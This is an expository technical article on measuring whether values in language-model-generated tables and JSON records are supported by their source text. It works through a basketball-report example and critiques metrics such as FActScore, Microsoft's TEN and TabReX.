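# Checking whether the values in tables and structured data written by language models are supported by the source text

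## What it means for a table value to be supported by its source

Text-to-table generation converts a written document into one or more tables. A closely related task produces a record in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other software can read directly. Businesses use language models for both, for example to turn an invoice into a row in an accounts database or a hospital letter into a patient record. Wu, Zhang and Li (2021), in *Text-to-Table*, defined the task in its current form and trained a model on pairs of texts and tables. Many later systems skip the special training and put instructions in a prompt, often with a schema, which specifies the fields, types and nesting that the output must have.

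Anyone who relies on a table written by a language model needs to know whether its values come from the document it was based on, here called the source text. The unit to check is the entry, meaning one cell of a table or one field of a record, read together with its row and column or its field name. *Structuring the Unstructured* (Deng, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines a table as a set of rows, a set of columns, a caption, and a function that assigns a data entry to every pair of row and column. A reader can't tell what a number in a cell refers to without its row and column, so finding that number somewhere in the source text does little to show that the entry is supported.

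### Why valid form is no evidence

Software can guarantee that a model's output follows a schema. In constrained decoding, the program that runs the model blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises that responses will follow the schema but warns that they can still contain mistakes. Google's *Structured outputs* advises checking the values, because output can satisfy the schema and still be wrong in meaning.

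A value can pass schema validation without being supported by the source. In one of OpenAI's examples, the text is a single sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday, and the schema has fields for an event name, a date and a list of participants. "Wednesday" in the date field would pass validation just as "Friday" does, since both are strings. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which the source text supports the occupation "country music artist" but the record reads "American country music artist". A schema validator would accept that value too.

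A schema can even lead a model to make up a value. OpenAI's system requires the model to fill every field, and a field can stay empty only if the developer has allowed null, JSON's marker for "no value". If the science fair schema demanded a full calendar date and did not allow null, the model would have to write a date even though the sentence does not determine one. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, but this example suggests that a mismatch in one field is enough.

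### One number in a basketball table

Oestreich and Müller (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Decoding for Text-to-Table Generation*, include a small example that shows most of the problems. It comes from Rotowire, a collection of reports on American professional basketball games with accompanying statistics, which they used to compare free and schema-constrained generation. The source text says that the Atlanta Hawks beat the Orlando Magic 95–88 on a Friday. The two tables that go with it contain the following values, shown here with the rows and columns reordered.

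| Team | Wins | Losses | Points in the game | Points in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 19 | 41 | 88 | 21 |
| Hawks | 46 | 12 | 95 | |

| Player | Points | Rebounds | Assists | Steals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Horford | 17 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Jeff Teague | 17 | | 7 | 2 |
| Nikola Vucevic | 21 | 15 | | |

Suppose a model had written these tables from the report and an evaluator checks each entry. The opening sentence gives both teams' wins and losses and the final score, which supports six entries in the team table. The report also supports all nine filled entries in the player table: Horford had 17 points, 13 rebounds, four assists and two steals, Teague had 17 points, seven assists and two steals, and Vucevic had 21 points and 15 rebounds. The remaining entry, the Magic's 21 points in the fourth quarter, is unsupported because the report contains no quarter scores and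 they can't be worked out from the final score. The number 21 appears in the report only once, as Vucevic's point total for the game.

An entry is supported if the source text states it, or if it follows from the text, for the right entity, attribute, unit and time. It is contradicted if the text gives a different value, as it would be if the table gave the Magic 20 wins. It is invented if the text gives no value for it. The fourth-quarter 21 is therefore invented, even though the number 21 appears in the text. When the table is repaired, a contradicted entry should be replaced with the value from the text, and an invented one should be left blank.

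A program that looks for each number as a whole number in digits would raise four false alarms and miss one error in this example. It would fail to find Horford's 4 and 2 and Teague's 7 and 2, because the reporter spelled them out as words, but it would find the 21 and accept it. Converting number words into digits removes the false alarms but not the miss. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, a 2026 paper, describes a more careful procedure for business documents. The procedure gives a value in the wrong role a lower score than one beside its proper label, and it also tests for plausible range and for arithmetic between fields. The label test applies to the 21, which appears beside a player's name in the report. The range test would not help, since 21 points is ordinary for a quarter and fits within a total of 88.

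### The text and the answer key

A source check compares an entry with the source text, as the evaluator did above. A more common procedure compares the output with an answer key (also called "gold data" or "ground truth"), a table that the evaluators take as correct. The two procedures can disagree. They do in the basketball example because the printed tables, which no model wrote, are Rotowire's answer key.

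Rotowire's statistics come from the games' box scores, so the Magic may well have scored 21 in that quarter. When Wu and colleagues adapted the collection for text-to-table work, they removed table content that did not appear in the texts. The 21 probably remained because it matched Vucevic's 21 in the text. Another example in their paper fits that explanation. The table gives the Milwaukee Bucks 22 points in the second quarter, but in the report, 22 appears only as the Denver Nuggets' third-quarter lead and their number of wins.

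A model that leaves the fourth-quarter cell blank has read the report correctly, but scoring it against this key with the cell-level method that Oestreich and Müller use would count the blank as a missed value. The same method would give full credit to a model that writes 21.

How often this happens is less certain. In *Map&Make*, Ahuja, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) checked every sample in the Rotowire test set against its text by hand. They flagged 613 entries in the team tables and 7,310 in the player tables as hallucinated, and found 1,137 and 1,752 entries missing. Based on the average table sizes that Wu and colleagues report, the flagged entries would be roughly 13% of the filled team entries and over 40% of the filled player entries. The player figure looks high compared with the example above, where the text supports all nine entries. This may be partly because Ahuja and colleagues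 applied a stricter rule, keeping only statistics about the game being reported. Even if the true rate were a fraction of the player figure, a match with the key would be poor evidence that the text supports a value.

Source checks that need no answer key, such as *TabReX* (2025), do not inherit these errors. But they depend on an automatic reading of the text, which can introduce other errors.

Studies also define "faithfulness" differently. Deng and colleagues use it for a score that combines the output's accuracy with its completeness, while Singh and colleagues use it for the overlap in words between a value and the answer key. A faithfulness of 0.87 in one study is therefore not comparable with 0.87 in the other, and neither figure is the share of entries that the text supports.

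### The ancestor: checking atomic facts

The entry-by-entry method comes from work on ordinary prose. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a model-written biography was right. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so the researchers split each text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checked whether a chosen knowledge source supported each fact. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, uses the same two steps, which it calls atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation.

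For a response *y* containing the set of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts that it answers. With Wikipedia as the source and 183 people as subjects, human annotators arrived at 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. These are systems of 2023, and the figures matter here for the method.

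A table is already divided into cells, so much of the first step, splitting the text into separate statements, is already done. Combining the Magic's row, the column heading and the value 21 gives the statement "The Magic scored 21 points in the fourth quarter", which can then be checked. Some cells still need splitting. For example, "American country music artist" gives both a nationality and an occupation, and the source supports only one of them. The source is also now the single document that the model received, instead of an encyclopedia.

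FActScore has one label, "not supported", where the definitions above have two. Min and colleagues checked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the relevant pages neither stated nor contradicted the claim, as with a film that was not mentioned on an actress's page. The remaining ten included subjective statements and three mistakes by the annotators. A single proportion of unsupported values can therefore combine misread values with values that have no basis in the source, and a developer would fix these differently.

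### What to divide by

The hallucination rate is the share of entries, or of their content, that a check cannot trace to the source text. We can calculate at least seven different rates for the basketball tables, even though they contain only one bad entry between them.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filled entries in the team table | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| All entries in the team table, blank included | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
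| Filled entries in both tables, pooled | 1 of 16 | 6.3% |
| All entries in both tables, blanks included | 1 of 20 | 5.0% |
| Average of the two tables' rates, filled entries only | (14.3% + 0%) / 2 | 7.1% |
| Tables with at least one unsupported entry | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Games with at least one unsupported entry | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All of these measures are valid. Pooling weights every entry equally, so large tables dominate the result, while averaging over tables weights every table equally, so an error in a small table counts for more. Someone who loads whole records into a database may care most about the last two rows, which show that half of the tables and none of the games are free of error. Small error rates per entry also add up quickly. If each of 16 entries had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, only about 72% of games would be entirely right. Singh and colleagues report a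 similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which matched the answer key on about 80% of values and about 47% of complete records.

Whether a study counts refusals can change a comparison just as much. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biography prompts, and its supported share of 58.3% excludes them. Including refusals in the denominator lowers that share to 50.0% and reduces ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from 15.8 percentage points to 7.7. If a study reports a rate without its denominator, readers cannot tell which comparison it is making.

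A hallucination rate also needs to be reported with coverage, the share of the relevant source content that reaches the output. An empty table has no unsupported entries, so its hallucination rate is zero, or undefined if only filled entries count. Min and colleagues note that their own measure captures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. The basketball report contains 15 values that fit the rows and columns of the two tables, and the tables include all 15, so coverage is 100%. If the model had returned only the Hawks' 95 points, its hallucination rate would be zero and its coverage 1 in 15, or 6.7%.

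Leaving out content can also make the rate worse. Deleting the player table raises the pooled rate from 6.3% to 14.3%, although the model has made no new error, and lowers coverage to 6 in 15, or 40%. The best possible output for these tables has 15 supported entries and five blanks.

FActScore assumes that every fact matters equally, and most rates for tables make the same assumption about values. A wrong fax number on an invoice therefore counts as much as a wrong total.

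### Judging an entry in its context

FActScore also assumes that whether a source supports a claim is not open to debate, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, where two annotators working on the same material agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which model wrote the biographies. The assumptions can be less safe for tables made from reports, contracts or meeting notes.

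The most common error is putting a correct value in the wrong place, and the basketball report contains several numbers that could be misplaced this way. Atlanta leads Toronto by nine games in the standings, so a 9 for Atlanta in a column headed "lead in points" would have the right team but the wrong unit. The Magic lost a seven-point lead with 43 seconds to play, but that was on Wednesday against Miami, so the same 7 in a table about Friday's game would have the wrong date. Ahuja and colleagues note that such reports often contain material about other games.

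Values can also end up in the wrong column. Wu and colleagues show a row for the player Rajon Rondo, who had 18 assists, 7 points and 8 rebounds. Their basic model left out one empty cell, which shifted the later values one column to the left and put the 7 under personal fouls and the 8 under points. Their clean-up step for malformed rows adds blank cells at the end, which would give this row the right length but leave those values in the wrong columns.

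Differences in wording can make supported values look unsupported. Reporters call the Knicks "New York", and a program that compares strings will not match the two names. Singh and colleagues' main measure gives no credit for "United States" where the answer key has "American". Checks also need some tolerance for rounding. In one Rotowire report, a team makes 4 of 18 three-point shots, which the report rounds to 22 percent and a calculator would give as about 22.2%. Both figures should pass, but whether "about a fifth" should pass depends on what the column is for. Vague statements can support a range without supporting a specific value in it. The Hawks' report describes Kyle Korver as the only Atlanta starter who did not reach double figures, which supports "under 10 points" but not 8.

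Some entries must be calculated because no sentence in the source states them. A report that the Nets led the Wizards 31–14 after the first quarter implies that the Wizards had scored 14. LiveSum, a collection of football commentaries averaging over 1,100 words, requires totals of events such as shots and fouls. An entry of "11 fouls" is supported by eleven separate passages and the absence of a twelfth. Models of the GPT-4o generation often got such totals wrong. Ahuja and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given a plain step-by-step prompt, made no errors in the columns for goals and red cards but got about 80% of the entries for shots and fouls wrong. They call overcounts hallucinations, but under the definitions used here any wrong total is a contradicted entry, because the commentary determines the right one.

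The four blanks in the basketball tables are all correct because the report gives no value for any of them. But a blank looks the same when the model has missed a value, so each one has to be checked against the text. In an example from Google's guide, a cookie recipe mentions 9 to 11 minutes of baking, and the schema has an optional field for preparation time. The sample output omits that field. A value of 10 would have looked reasonable, but it would have been invented, because the recipe gives only a baking time.

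Finally, support is different from truth. The basketball report dates the game only to a Friday. A model might fill in the correct year from its knowledge of basketball history, but a source check would still mark the year as invented. That is the right verdict for a user who means to cite the document, though it may seem pedantic to one who wants a complete database. The reverse case, in which a value is supported but false, is more troublesome. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article with one award for the film *Kick* in its table and a claim of several in its prose. The news story cited for that claim did not back it. An entry copied from the prose would be supported by the article but still false.

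## Searching for each value in the text: Microsoft's TEN system

The simplest source check searches the source text for each value and flags any it can't find. In *TEN*, Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft system that runs this check while it builds a table. They also score the finished tables both with this check and by comparing them with the correct tables, so readers can see how closely the two measures agree.

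TEN rebuilds tables that have lost their layout, as often happens when someone copies a table out of a PDF. In one test case, a line from a company's balance sheet has become "(a) Property, Plant and Equipment 3 513.49 211.06". The 3 refers to a note in the accounts, and the other two numbers are the values for March 2024 and March 2023. The PDF's columns made this clear, but in the copied text the column headings have also run together, so only the order of the numbers shows what they mean. However, almost every value that belongs in the table is already in the text in the right form, so a search should work better here than on a news report or a contract.

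### How TEN builds and checks a table

A language model first drafts the table. The prompt instructs the model to identify, before writing any table, what separates the rows and where one sub-table ends and the next begins. Mehrotra and colleagues call this step structural decomposition.

A program of hand-written rules then checks the draft. It flags empty rows, unbalanced brackets, columns that mix different kinds of data, and cells that seem to hold two values, such as "102, 205". It also looks for numbers split by a wrong separator, such as 12,345 spread over two cells as 12 and 345. Finally, it compares the draft with the source text to calculate coverage and a hallucination rate.

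The rules raise false alarms, because a correct table can have irregular columns. So a second language model, the critic, reads the draft and the list of rule violations, identifies the violations that matter, and writes advice on how to fix the table. The first model then revises the table, and the process repeats until the scores are good enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. Most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds.

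The instructions for these later steps mainly concern layout. The critic may suggest moving content but not adding or deleting data, and the model that redraws the table may split or move values but not add rows or columns. If both models follow these instructions, an invented number in the first draft will remain in the final one.

### Two definitions of the hallucination rate

TEN's coverage is the share of the source text that reaches the table:

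$$\text{Coverage} = 1 - \frac{|U|}{|S|}$$

Here |*S*| is the number of letters and digits in the source text, and |*U*| is the number of those that string matching can't find in the table. This measure suits copied tables, where nearly all of the text belongs in the output. A perfect table made from a basketball report would score badly, because most of the report is prose that doesn't belong in a table.

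The hallucination rate runs in the other direction, from the table to the text. It averages the unmatched share of the cells within each row, and then averages the rows. For a table with *R* rows, where row *i* has *nᵢ* cells and an unmatched share of *hᵢ*, and *mᵢⱼ* is the "cell coverage" of its *j*th cell, the rate *H* is

$$H = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_R}{R}, \qquad h_i = 1 - \frac{m_{i,1} + m_{i,2} + \dots + m_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

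A cell's coverage is 1 if all of its content matches the source text, 0 if none does, and between 0 and 1 for a partial match. In a row of four cells, three full matches and one half match give an unmatched share of 0.5 / 4, or 0.125. The overall rate is the average of these shares, with every row weighted equally whatever its length. If one of the two cells in a short row is unmatched and all eight cells in a long row match, the rate is 0.25, although only one cell in ten is unmatched.

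Mehrotra and colleagues don't say how they measure a partial match, which matters a good deal for numbers. If the model had written 211.60 instead of 211.06, a program that compares characters could give the cell most of the credit because the two strings are nearly the same, even though the entry is wrong.

The algorithm in their appendix instead defines the rate as the share of table tokens that do not occur in the input. This version gives no partial credit within a token, and long labels lower the rate when their words occur in the input. If the balance sheet row had an invented number in its last cell, one of its four cells would be unmatched, for a rate of 0.25. If "(a)" and each word and number count as one token, the same row has eight tokens and a rate of 0.125. The published results presumably use the average over cells, since the description of the evaluation gives that version,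 while the token share helps determine when the loop stops.

Neither definition accounts for where a value appears in the table, so shuffling all the cells would not change the token share.

### Better tables with much the same rate

Mehrotra and colleagues tested what each part of TEN contributes by running it with parts switched off, on 1,000 tables from each of four collections: WikiTables (from Wikipedia), BrokenCSV (messy data files), PubTabNet (from scientific articles) and FinTabNet (from company reports). Each cell below shows the hallucination rate, then the percentage of tables that matched the answer key exactly in both structure and content.

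| Feedback | WikiTables | BrokenCSV | PubTabNet | FinTabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 / 15.2% | 0.17 / 60.3% | 0.18 / 17.2% | 0.17 / 12.9% |
| Rules only | 0.11 / 20.4% | 0.14 / 68.9% | 0.15 / 21.3% | 0.15 / 20.3% |
| Critic only | 0.11 / 27.9% | 0.15 / 72.5% | 0.11 / 22.8% | 0.11 / 18.7% |
| Rules and critic | 0.11 / 36.8% | 0.15 / 81.6% | 0.14 / 61.6% | 0.15 / 21.7% |

The full loop lowers the hallucination rate only from 0.13–0.18 to 0.11–0.15. Coverage was already high and rises slightly, from 0.90–0.94 to 0.91–0.97. Exact matches improve much more, and on PubTabNet they more than triple.

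A version with a lower hallucination rate can get far fewer tables exactly right. On PubTabNet, the critic alone has the lowest hallucination rate, 0.11, but gets only 22.8% of tables exactly right. Adding the rules raises the hallucination rate to 0.14, but also raises the share of exactly right tables to 61.6%.

One reason is that the search can't detect most of the errors TEN repairs. In a medical table from PubTabNet, "Psoriatic spondyloarthritis" was a heading that spanned two columns of patients. The first draft made it a separate, empty column. The critic flagged the mistake, and the next draft left that column out. This repair can determine whether the table matches the key, but every word and number in the first draft was already in the source text.

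Repairs can also introduce text that the search can't find. A revenue table in the appendix contains the string "inthousands" because copying removed the space. TEN correctly changed it to "in thousands", but this added two tokens that are not in the input. TEN also gave the list of regions the heading "Region", which is not in the copied text. Mehrotra and colleagues' definition of hallucination includes such additions, but they do far less harm than an invented revenue figure.

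The rate may also penalize tables that are entirely correct. On BrokenCSV, the full system rebuilt 81.6% of the tables exactly, yet the average hallucination rate was 0.15. If the exact tables all scored zero, the remaining 18.4% would need an average rate of about 0.8. But coverage averaged 0.97 across all tables, so those remaining tables must have averaged at least about 84%. Tables that keep so much of their source text are unlikely to be four-fifths untraceable, so the matching probably gives some correct tables a nonzero rate too. Blank cells could be a cause, since the formula doesn't say how to score them. In that case, a difference of 0.03 between two systems could come from formatting as easily as from invented values.

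The appendix also compares three prompts: a plain instruction to build a table, a "chain-of-thought" prompt that tells the model to think step by step, and structural decomposition. Across all models and collections, the hallucination rate ranges from 0.12 to 0.21 with both the plain and chain-of-thought prompts, and from 0.10 to 0.21 with structural decomposition. Structural decomposition had a lower rate than the plain prompt in 18 of 24 comparisons (six models on four collections), mostly by 0.02 to 0.04, and more exact matches in 22. On BrokenCSV, the rate rose for three of the six models, including GPT-4, where it went from 0.14 to 0.15 while exact matches went from 45% to 81.6%.

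Mehrotra and colleagues say in their abstract that TEN achieves "substantially reduced hallucination rates". But in the statistical analysis in their appendix, they describe the differences between prompts as minor and dependent on the dataset, which fits the numbers better. TEN clearly produces better tables, but the evidence that it hallucinates much less is weak.

### What spreadsheet users had to fix

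Mehrotra and colleagues also recruited 21 regular Excel users to compare TEN with a weaker version that used the chain-of-thought prompt. Each participant worked on two to four of 20 tables from real financial documents, and three people saw each table. Participants were given the correct table, edited the output of both versions to match it, and then rated each version on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher was better or easier.

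| Question | TEN | Weaker version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the table? | 4.97 | 4.30 | 0.02 |
| How easy was it to verify? | 5.45 | 5.30 | 0.51 |
| How easy was it to fix? | 5.68 | 5.25 | 0.08 |

Participants found TEN's tables more accurate, but there was no significant difference in the effort needed to verify or fix them. Recordings of the sessions showed that participants had to add missing data in 42 of the 60 trials with the weaker version and in only 17 with TEN. But they had to realign misplaced data in 40 trials with TEN and in 28 with the weaker version. They rated verification as significantly harder when a table needed realigning or had wrong values to correct, while missing data made no significant difference. This may explain why TEN didn't significantly reduce the effort, since its tables needed missing data added less often but needed realigning more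 often.

In 19 trials with TEN and 21 with the weaker version, participants had to delete content that was not in the original. This is the closest the study comes to a human count of invented entries, and the similarity is consistent with the small differences in hallucination rate.

The study has several limits. Both versions came from the same research team, the participants had no stake in the data, and the person running the session gave a hint when someone missed a crucial error. Comparing a table with a clean copy is also much easier than checking it against the source text, so the ratings probably understate how much work verification takes in ordinary use. The versions also used different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules or the critic.

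### Wrong values that the search accepts

The basketball example from Oestreich and Müller has an unsupported entry, 21 points for the Magic in the fourth quarter. TEN's check would accept it because the string "21" appears in the source text as Nikola Vucevic's total for the game. The cell counts as fully covered and adds nothing to the rate.

Of the two basketball tables, the team table contains the only unsupported entry but gets the better score. Its hallucination rate is zero because all its filled cells occur in the report. The report supports every value in the player table, but a search for whole numbers misses the four that the reporter spelled out. These are two of the five cells in Al Horford's row, two of five in Jeff Teague's and none in Vucevic's, which gives a rate of 0.27. (This treats blanks as matched. The token share happens to give the same figure if it leaves out the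 headings.) TEN's formula was not intended for prose, but anyone who uses it that way will meet this problem.

A looser search, which accepts a digit anywhere in the text, would match all four missing values to digits inside longer numbers. The 4 occurs in 46, the 2 in 12 and the 7 in 17. Together, the longer numbers in this report contain every digit from 1 to 9, so the search would accept any value from 1 to 9, even if the model had made it up.

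A wrong value can pass an exact search because it occurs somewhere in the text. Kolluru, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Generative-Tagging Decoding for Efficient Product Attribute-Value Extraction*, tested a system at Amazon that fills in product records only by copying stretches of the product description, so every value passes such a search. A second model, whose verdicts agreed with a human audit 99% of the time, accepted 97.4% of the entries. The other 2.6% were wrong or impossible to verify.

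The proportion can be much higher when similar fields could hold the same numbers. *Demystifying Funding* (2026), a project to build a dataset of UK funding, analyzes the 60 errors made by its best setup. In 47 of them, the model filled in a field that should have been empty. It confused one field with another in 17 of these cases, most often the maximum and minimum duration, and made the value up in 26. Three more values came from the document's metadata and one from an unrelated passage. A search of the whole document would catch the 26 fabricated values but would presumably accept the other 21.

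### Correct values that the search rejects

False alarms come mainly from values the model has rewritten. A schema may require dates in the form 2024-03-31, but the balance sheet above has "March 31,2024". A token search will not find the new date, and a partial match will find the year and the day but not "03".

Kolluru and colleagues searched product descriptions for the values of attributes that a model would normally copy, such as a brand or a list of ingredients, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and trailing decimals. The search flagged as missing 3.0% of the values from a purely generative model and 1.3% of those from a hybrid, which copies common attributes and generates the rest. The researchers examined 250 of the flagged values by hand and estimated that the true fabrication rates were about 0.12% and 0.04%. About one in 25 of the generative model's flagged values was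 therefore fabricated, and about one in 30 of the hybrid's.

Most of the false alarms were values whose parts were reordered, such as "100-240V AC" for "AC 100-240V", or values with a converted unit, such as "5 LB (2.27kg)" for "5 Lb". The real fabrications included invented weights and guessed product codes.

In the raw search results, the hybrid appeared to hallucinate less than half as often as the generative model. After the audit, one system had about five cases and the other had two or three, too few to separate them. A string search favors any system that copies, because copied text always matches. Kolluru and colleagues point this out, although the bias favors their own hybrid.

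Calculated values cause a different kind of false alarm. The basketball report gives the Magic 19 wins and 41 losses, so an entry of 60 in a column for games played would follow from the text. A search would reject that entry unless 60 happened to appear elsewhere in the report, in which case it would accept it for the wrong reason. To check the entry properly, the program needs a rule for which numbers to add, which better string matching can't provide. The procedure in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* has such a rule for invoices, which tests whether the line items add up to the subtotal. This works because someone has specified the relation between the fields in advance.

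### Making the match more flexible

The usual remedy for rewritten values is normalization, which converts the extracted value and the source value to a common form before comparing them. In *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) extract data on solar cells, convert all quantities to standard units and flag any whose dimensions don't fit the field. They also remove physically impossible values, such as efficiencies above the theoretical limit for a solar cell. This kind of test can catch a misplaced number that a text search would accept, but only if the number is impossible in its new position.

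Some rules for comparing numbers also allow a tolerance. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a study of papers on intercropping, counts a number as correct if it is within 2% of the answer key, after converting units where necessary. It gives half credit if two numbers match only when their decimal points are removed, since the error may be one of scale. The same rules could be used to check values against a source text, but the right tolerance depends on the field. Two percent is reasonable for a crop yield, but in a basketball table it would count 94 points as correct for a team that scored 95.

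*TOPBENCH* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines normalization with other methods in a more elaborate procedure. The benchmark has 779 questions that require a model to predict something from a table, such as a new patient's insurance bill. The model answers in prose, and a second model, the judge, extracts the predicted values into JSON. Because the judge might hallucinate a value, it must also copy out the words that support each one. The procedure then checks the value and the quotation against the answer. The source text here is the first model's answer, which is usually much shorter than a contract or a scientific paper, but the steps could apply to any text.

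The program first cleans up the text by stripping out formatting commands, standardizing special characters and turning number words into digits. It then looks for the quotation. If the judge has replaced words with an ellipsis, the program splits the quotation there and checks that the pieces occur in the right order. It also accepts small changes of wording, such as "increased" for "increase", as long as the match scores at least 0.8.

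The next step compares numbers by their meaning. The program reads "1.5k" as 1,500, "20%" as 0.2 and "10 ± 2" as the range from 8 to 12. It also distinguishes lower limits from upper limits, so "more than 100" supports 100 as a lower limit but not as an upper one. The same logic would help check values against the basketball report's remark that Kyle Korver did not reach double figures.

If these comparisons fail, a language model decides whether the text entails the extracted claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. This allows for paraphrase. For example, if the text says that a price "skyrocketed", the model can accept the claim that it increased significantly.

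People checked 72 of the judge's extractions by hand, and 71 agreed with the original answer. In the other case, the answer offered several options and the judge recorded only one. This is a good result, but the audit covers the whole procedure, so it can't be used to work out how much each step contributed.

The order of the steps limits how useful the procedure would be for tables. Ji and colleagues run the entailment test only on values that string and number matching have failed to confirm. The test can therefore confirm a correct value that the search missed, but it is never run on a wrong value that the search accepted. If a model working from the basketball report gave 21 as the Magic's fourth-quarter score and quoted the words about Vucevic's 21 points, the quotation and the number would both match, and the check would end there. To catch the error, the entailment test would also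 have to run on values that pass the search, and it would need the full claim, "The Magic scored 21 points in the fourth quarter", because the number on its own is in the text.

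## Matching facts in the table to facts in the text: TabReX

A check has to compare whole facts, each value with its row and column, to catch a correct number in the wrong place. *TabReX* (December 2025), by Tejas Anvekar and colleagues at Arizona State University and Adobe Research, breaks both the table and the source text into short facts and matches the two lists. It needs no answer key.

### From cells and sentences to triples

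Each fact is a triple of subject, attribute and value. A short program converts the table to triples by fixed rules, taking the subject from the row heading, the attribute from the column heading and the value from the cell. It skips blank cells. The team table from the basketball example yields seven triples, including (Hawks, wins, 46) and (Magic, points in the fourth quarter, 21).

The source text has no rows or columns, so a language model has to find the triples. It is prompted to use the most specific entity or period as the subject, an attribute name that includes any condition, and a value with its unit. In one example from the prompt, a sentence gives an unemployment rate of 8.2% among single or previously married people in the non-aboriginal population, and the triple's attribute is the unemployment rate for people who are single or previously married. Without that condition, the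 8.2% would seem to support an entry for that whole population.

A program then pairs triples that have the same subject and attribute, and a language model tries to pair the rest, so that differences in wording or layout don't count as errors. In an example from the prompt, the text gives Copenhagen's shipment volume for 2014 as 448.6 million, and the table gives it as 449 million. The year is the subject of one triple and part of the attribute in the other, but the model should still pair them and record a difference of 400,000. The table also gives an average growth rate of 6.96%, which doesn't match any triple from the text.

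The facts that don't match exactly fall into three groups. A pair with different values points to a contradicted entry, a fact found only in the table points to an invented one, and a fact found only in the text lowers coverage.

### Errors that a search would pass

In an example on the *TabReX* project page, the text gives sales of $1000 for the first quarter and $1200 for the second, but the table swaps the two figures. A string search accepts the table because it finds both numbers in the text. The triples from the text and the table agree on subject and attribute but differ in value, so TabReX marks both cells as wrong.

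The same comparison should catch the table's invented entry of 21 fourth-quarter points for the Magic. The basketball report supports (Nikola Vucevic, points, 21) and (Magic, points, 88), but neither has both the subject and the attribute of the table's triple. The entry should therefore be labeled as extra, provided the language model leaves it unpaired. If the model paired it with the Magic's 88 points, it would label the entry as contradicted instead. In the report, Vucevic also led the Magic with 21 points. If the model took the Magic as the subject of that sentence, it would extract a triple giving the team 21 points, which could easily be paired with the invented entry.

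TabReX could wrongly flag calculated entries, such as a total of 60 games calculated from the Magic's wins and losses. The extraction prompt forbids adding data, and the alignment prompt lets the model use each triple only once, so the 60 would probably count as extra. The project page shows TabReX catching a wrong total, but the text in that example states the correct total.

### How the score works

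TabReX adds up two penalties, so a lower score is better. Slightly rearranged, they are

$$P_{\text{table}} = \beta_M\left(\alpha_r\frac{M_r}{N_r}+\alpha_c\frac{M_c}{N_c}\right)+\beta_E\left(\alpha_r\frac{E_r}{N_r}+\alpha_c\frac{E_c}{N_c}\right)$$

$$P_{\text{cell}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{cell}}}{N_{\text{cell}}}\left(\beta_M M_{\text{cell}}+\beta_E E_{\text{cell}}+\beta_P\,\Gamma\right)$$

Here *M* counts what is missing from the table and *E* counts what is extra, separately for rows, columns and cells. The *N* terms are the numbers of rows, columns and cells that the facts in the source text would fill. Γ is the sum of the relative errors in the numbers that differ, each multiplied by 0.9. The default β weights are 1.0 for missing content (β_M), 0.9 for extra content (β_E) and 0.8 for differing values (β_P). The default α weights are 0.9 for rows, 1.0 for columns and 0.8 for cells.

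Suppose the model extracts only six facts from the basketball report: each team's wins, losses and points. These fill two rows, three columns and six cells. The team table adds one column and one cell that the text does not support. The extra column adds 0.9 × 1.0 × 1/3, or 0.30, to the score, and the extra cell adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 1/6, or 0.12, for a total of 0.42. Without the fourth-quarter column, the score would be zero.

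Users can change the weights. Raising β_E increases the penalty for invented content, and raising β_M increases the penalty for omissions. Anvekar and colleagues suggest that finance may need precision and clinical data may need completeness. Doubling β_E would double the team table's score to 0.84.

The default weights penalize wrong numbers surprisingly little. The table below shows how much different errors would lower the score of an otherwise perfect team table, assuming the relative error is the difference divided by the correct value.

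| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Adding a fourth-quarter column with an invented 21 | 0.42 |
| Leaving out the Magic's 88 points | 0.13 |
| Writing 80 instead of 88 | 0.01 |

TabReX penalizes a wrong number less than a blank unless the number differs from the correct value by more than about 139%. A model that guesses could therefore score better than one that leaves uncertain cells empty, which is the opposite of what most users of a hallucination check would want. In the appendix's worked example, two wrong values contribute only 0.02 to a total of 0.54. Wrong words are also a problem, because the alignment step records the size of a difference only for numbers, and the formula doesn't define a penalty for a wrong name.

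The score also divides by the number of facts in the text, not the number of entries in the table, so it is not a hallucination rate. The same error therefore counts for less in a longer document with more facts. If the report had yielded 30 facts instead of six, the penalty for the invented cell would have been 0.024 instead of 0.12.

### When the model misses a fact in the text

If the model fails to extract a fact from the text, a correct entry looks invented. Suppose the model missed both mentions of steals in the basketball report and so listed only seven facts for the player table, covering three players and three attributes. The steals column, though correct, would then count as one extra column and two extra cells. The penalty would be 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51, higher than the 0.42 for the team table, which does contain an invented value.

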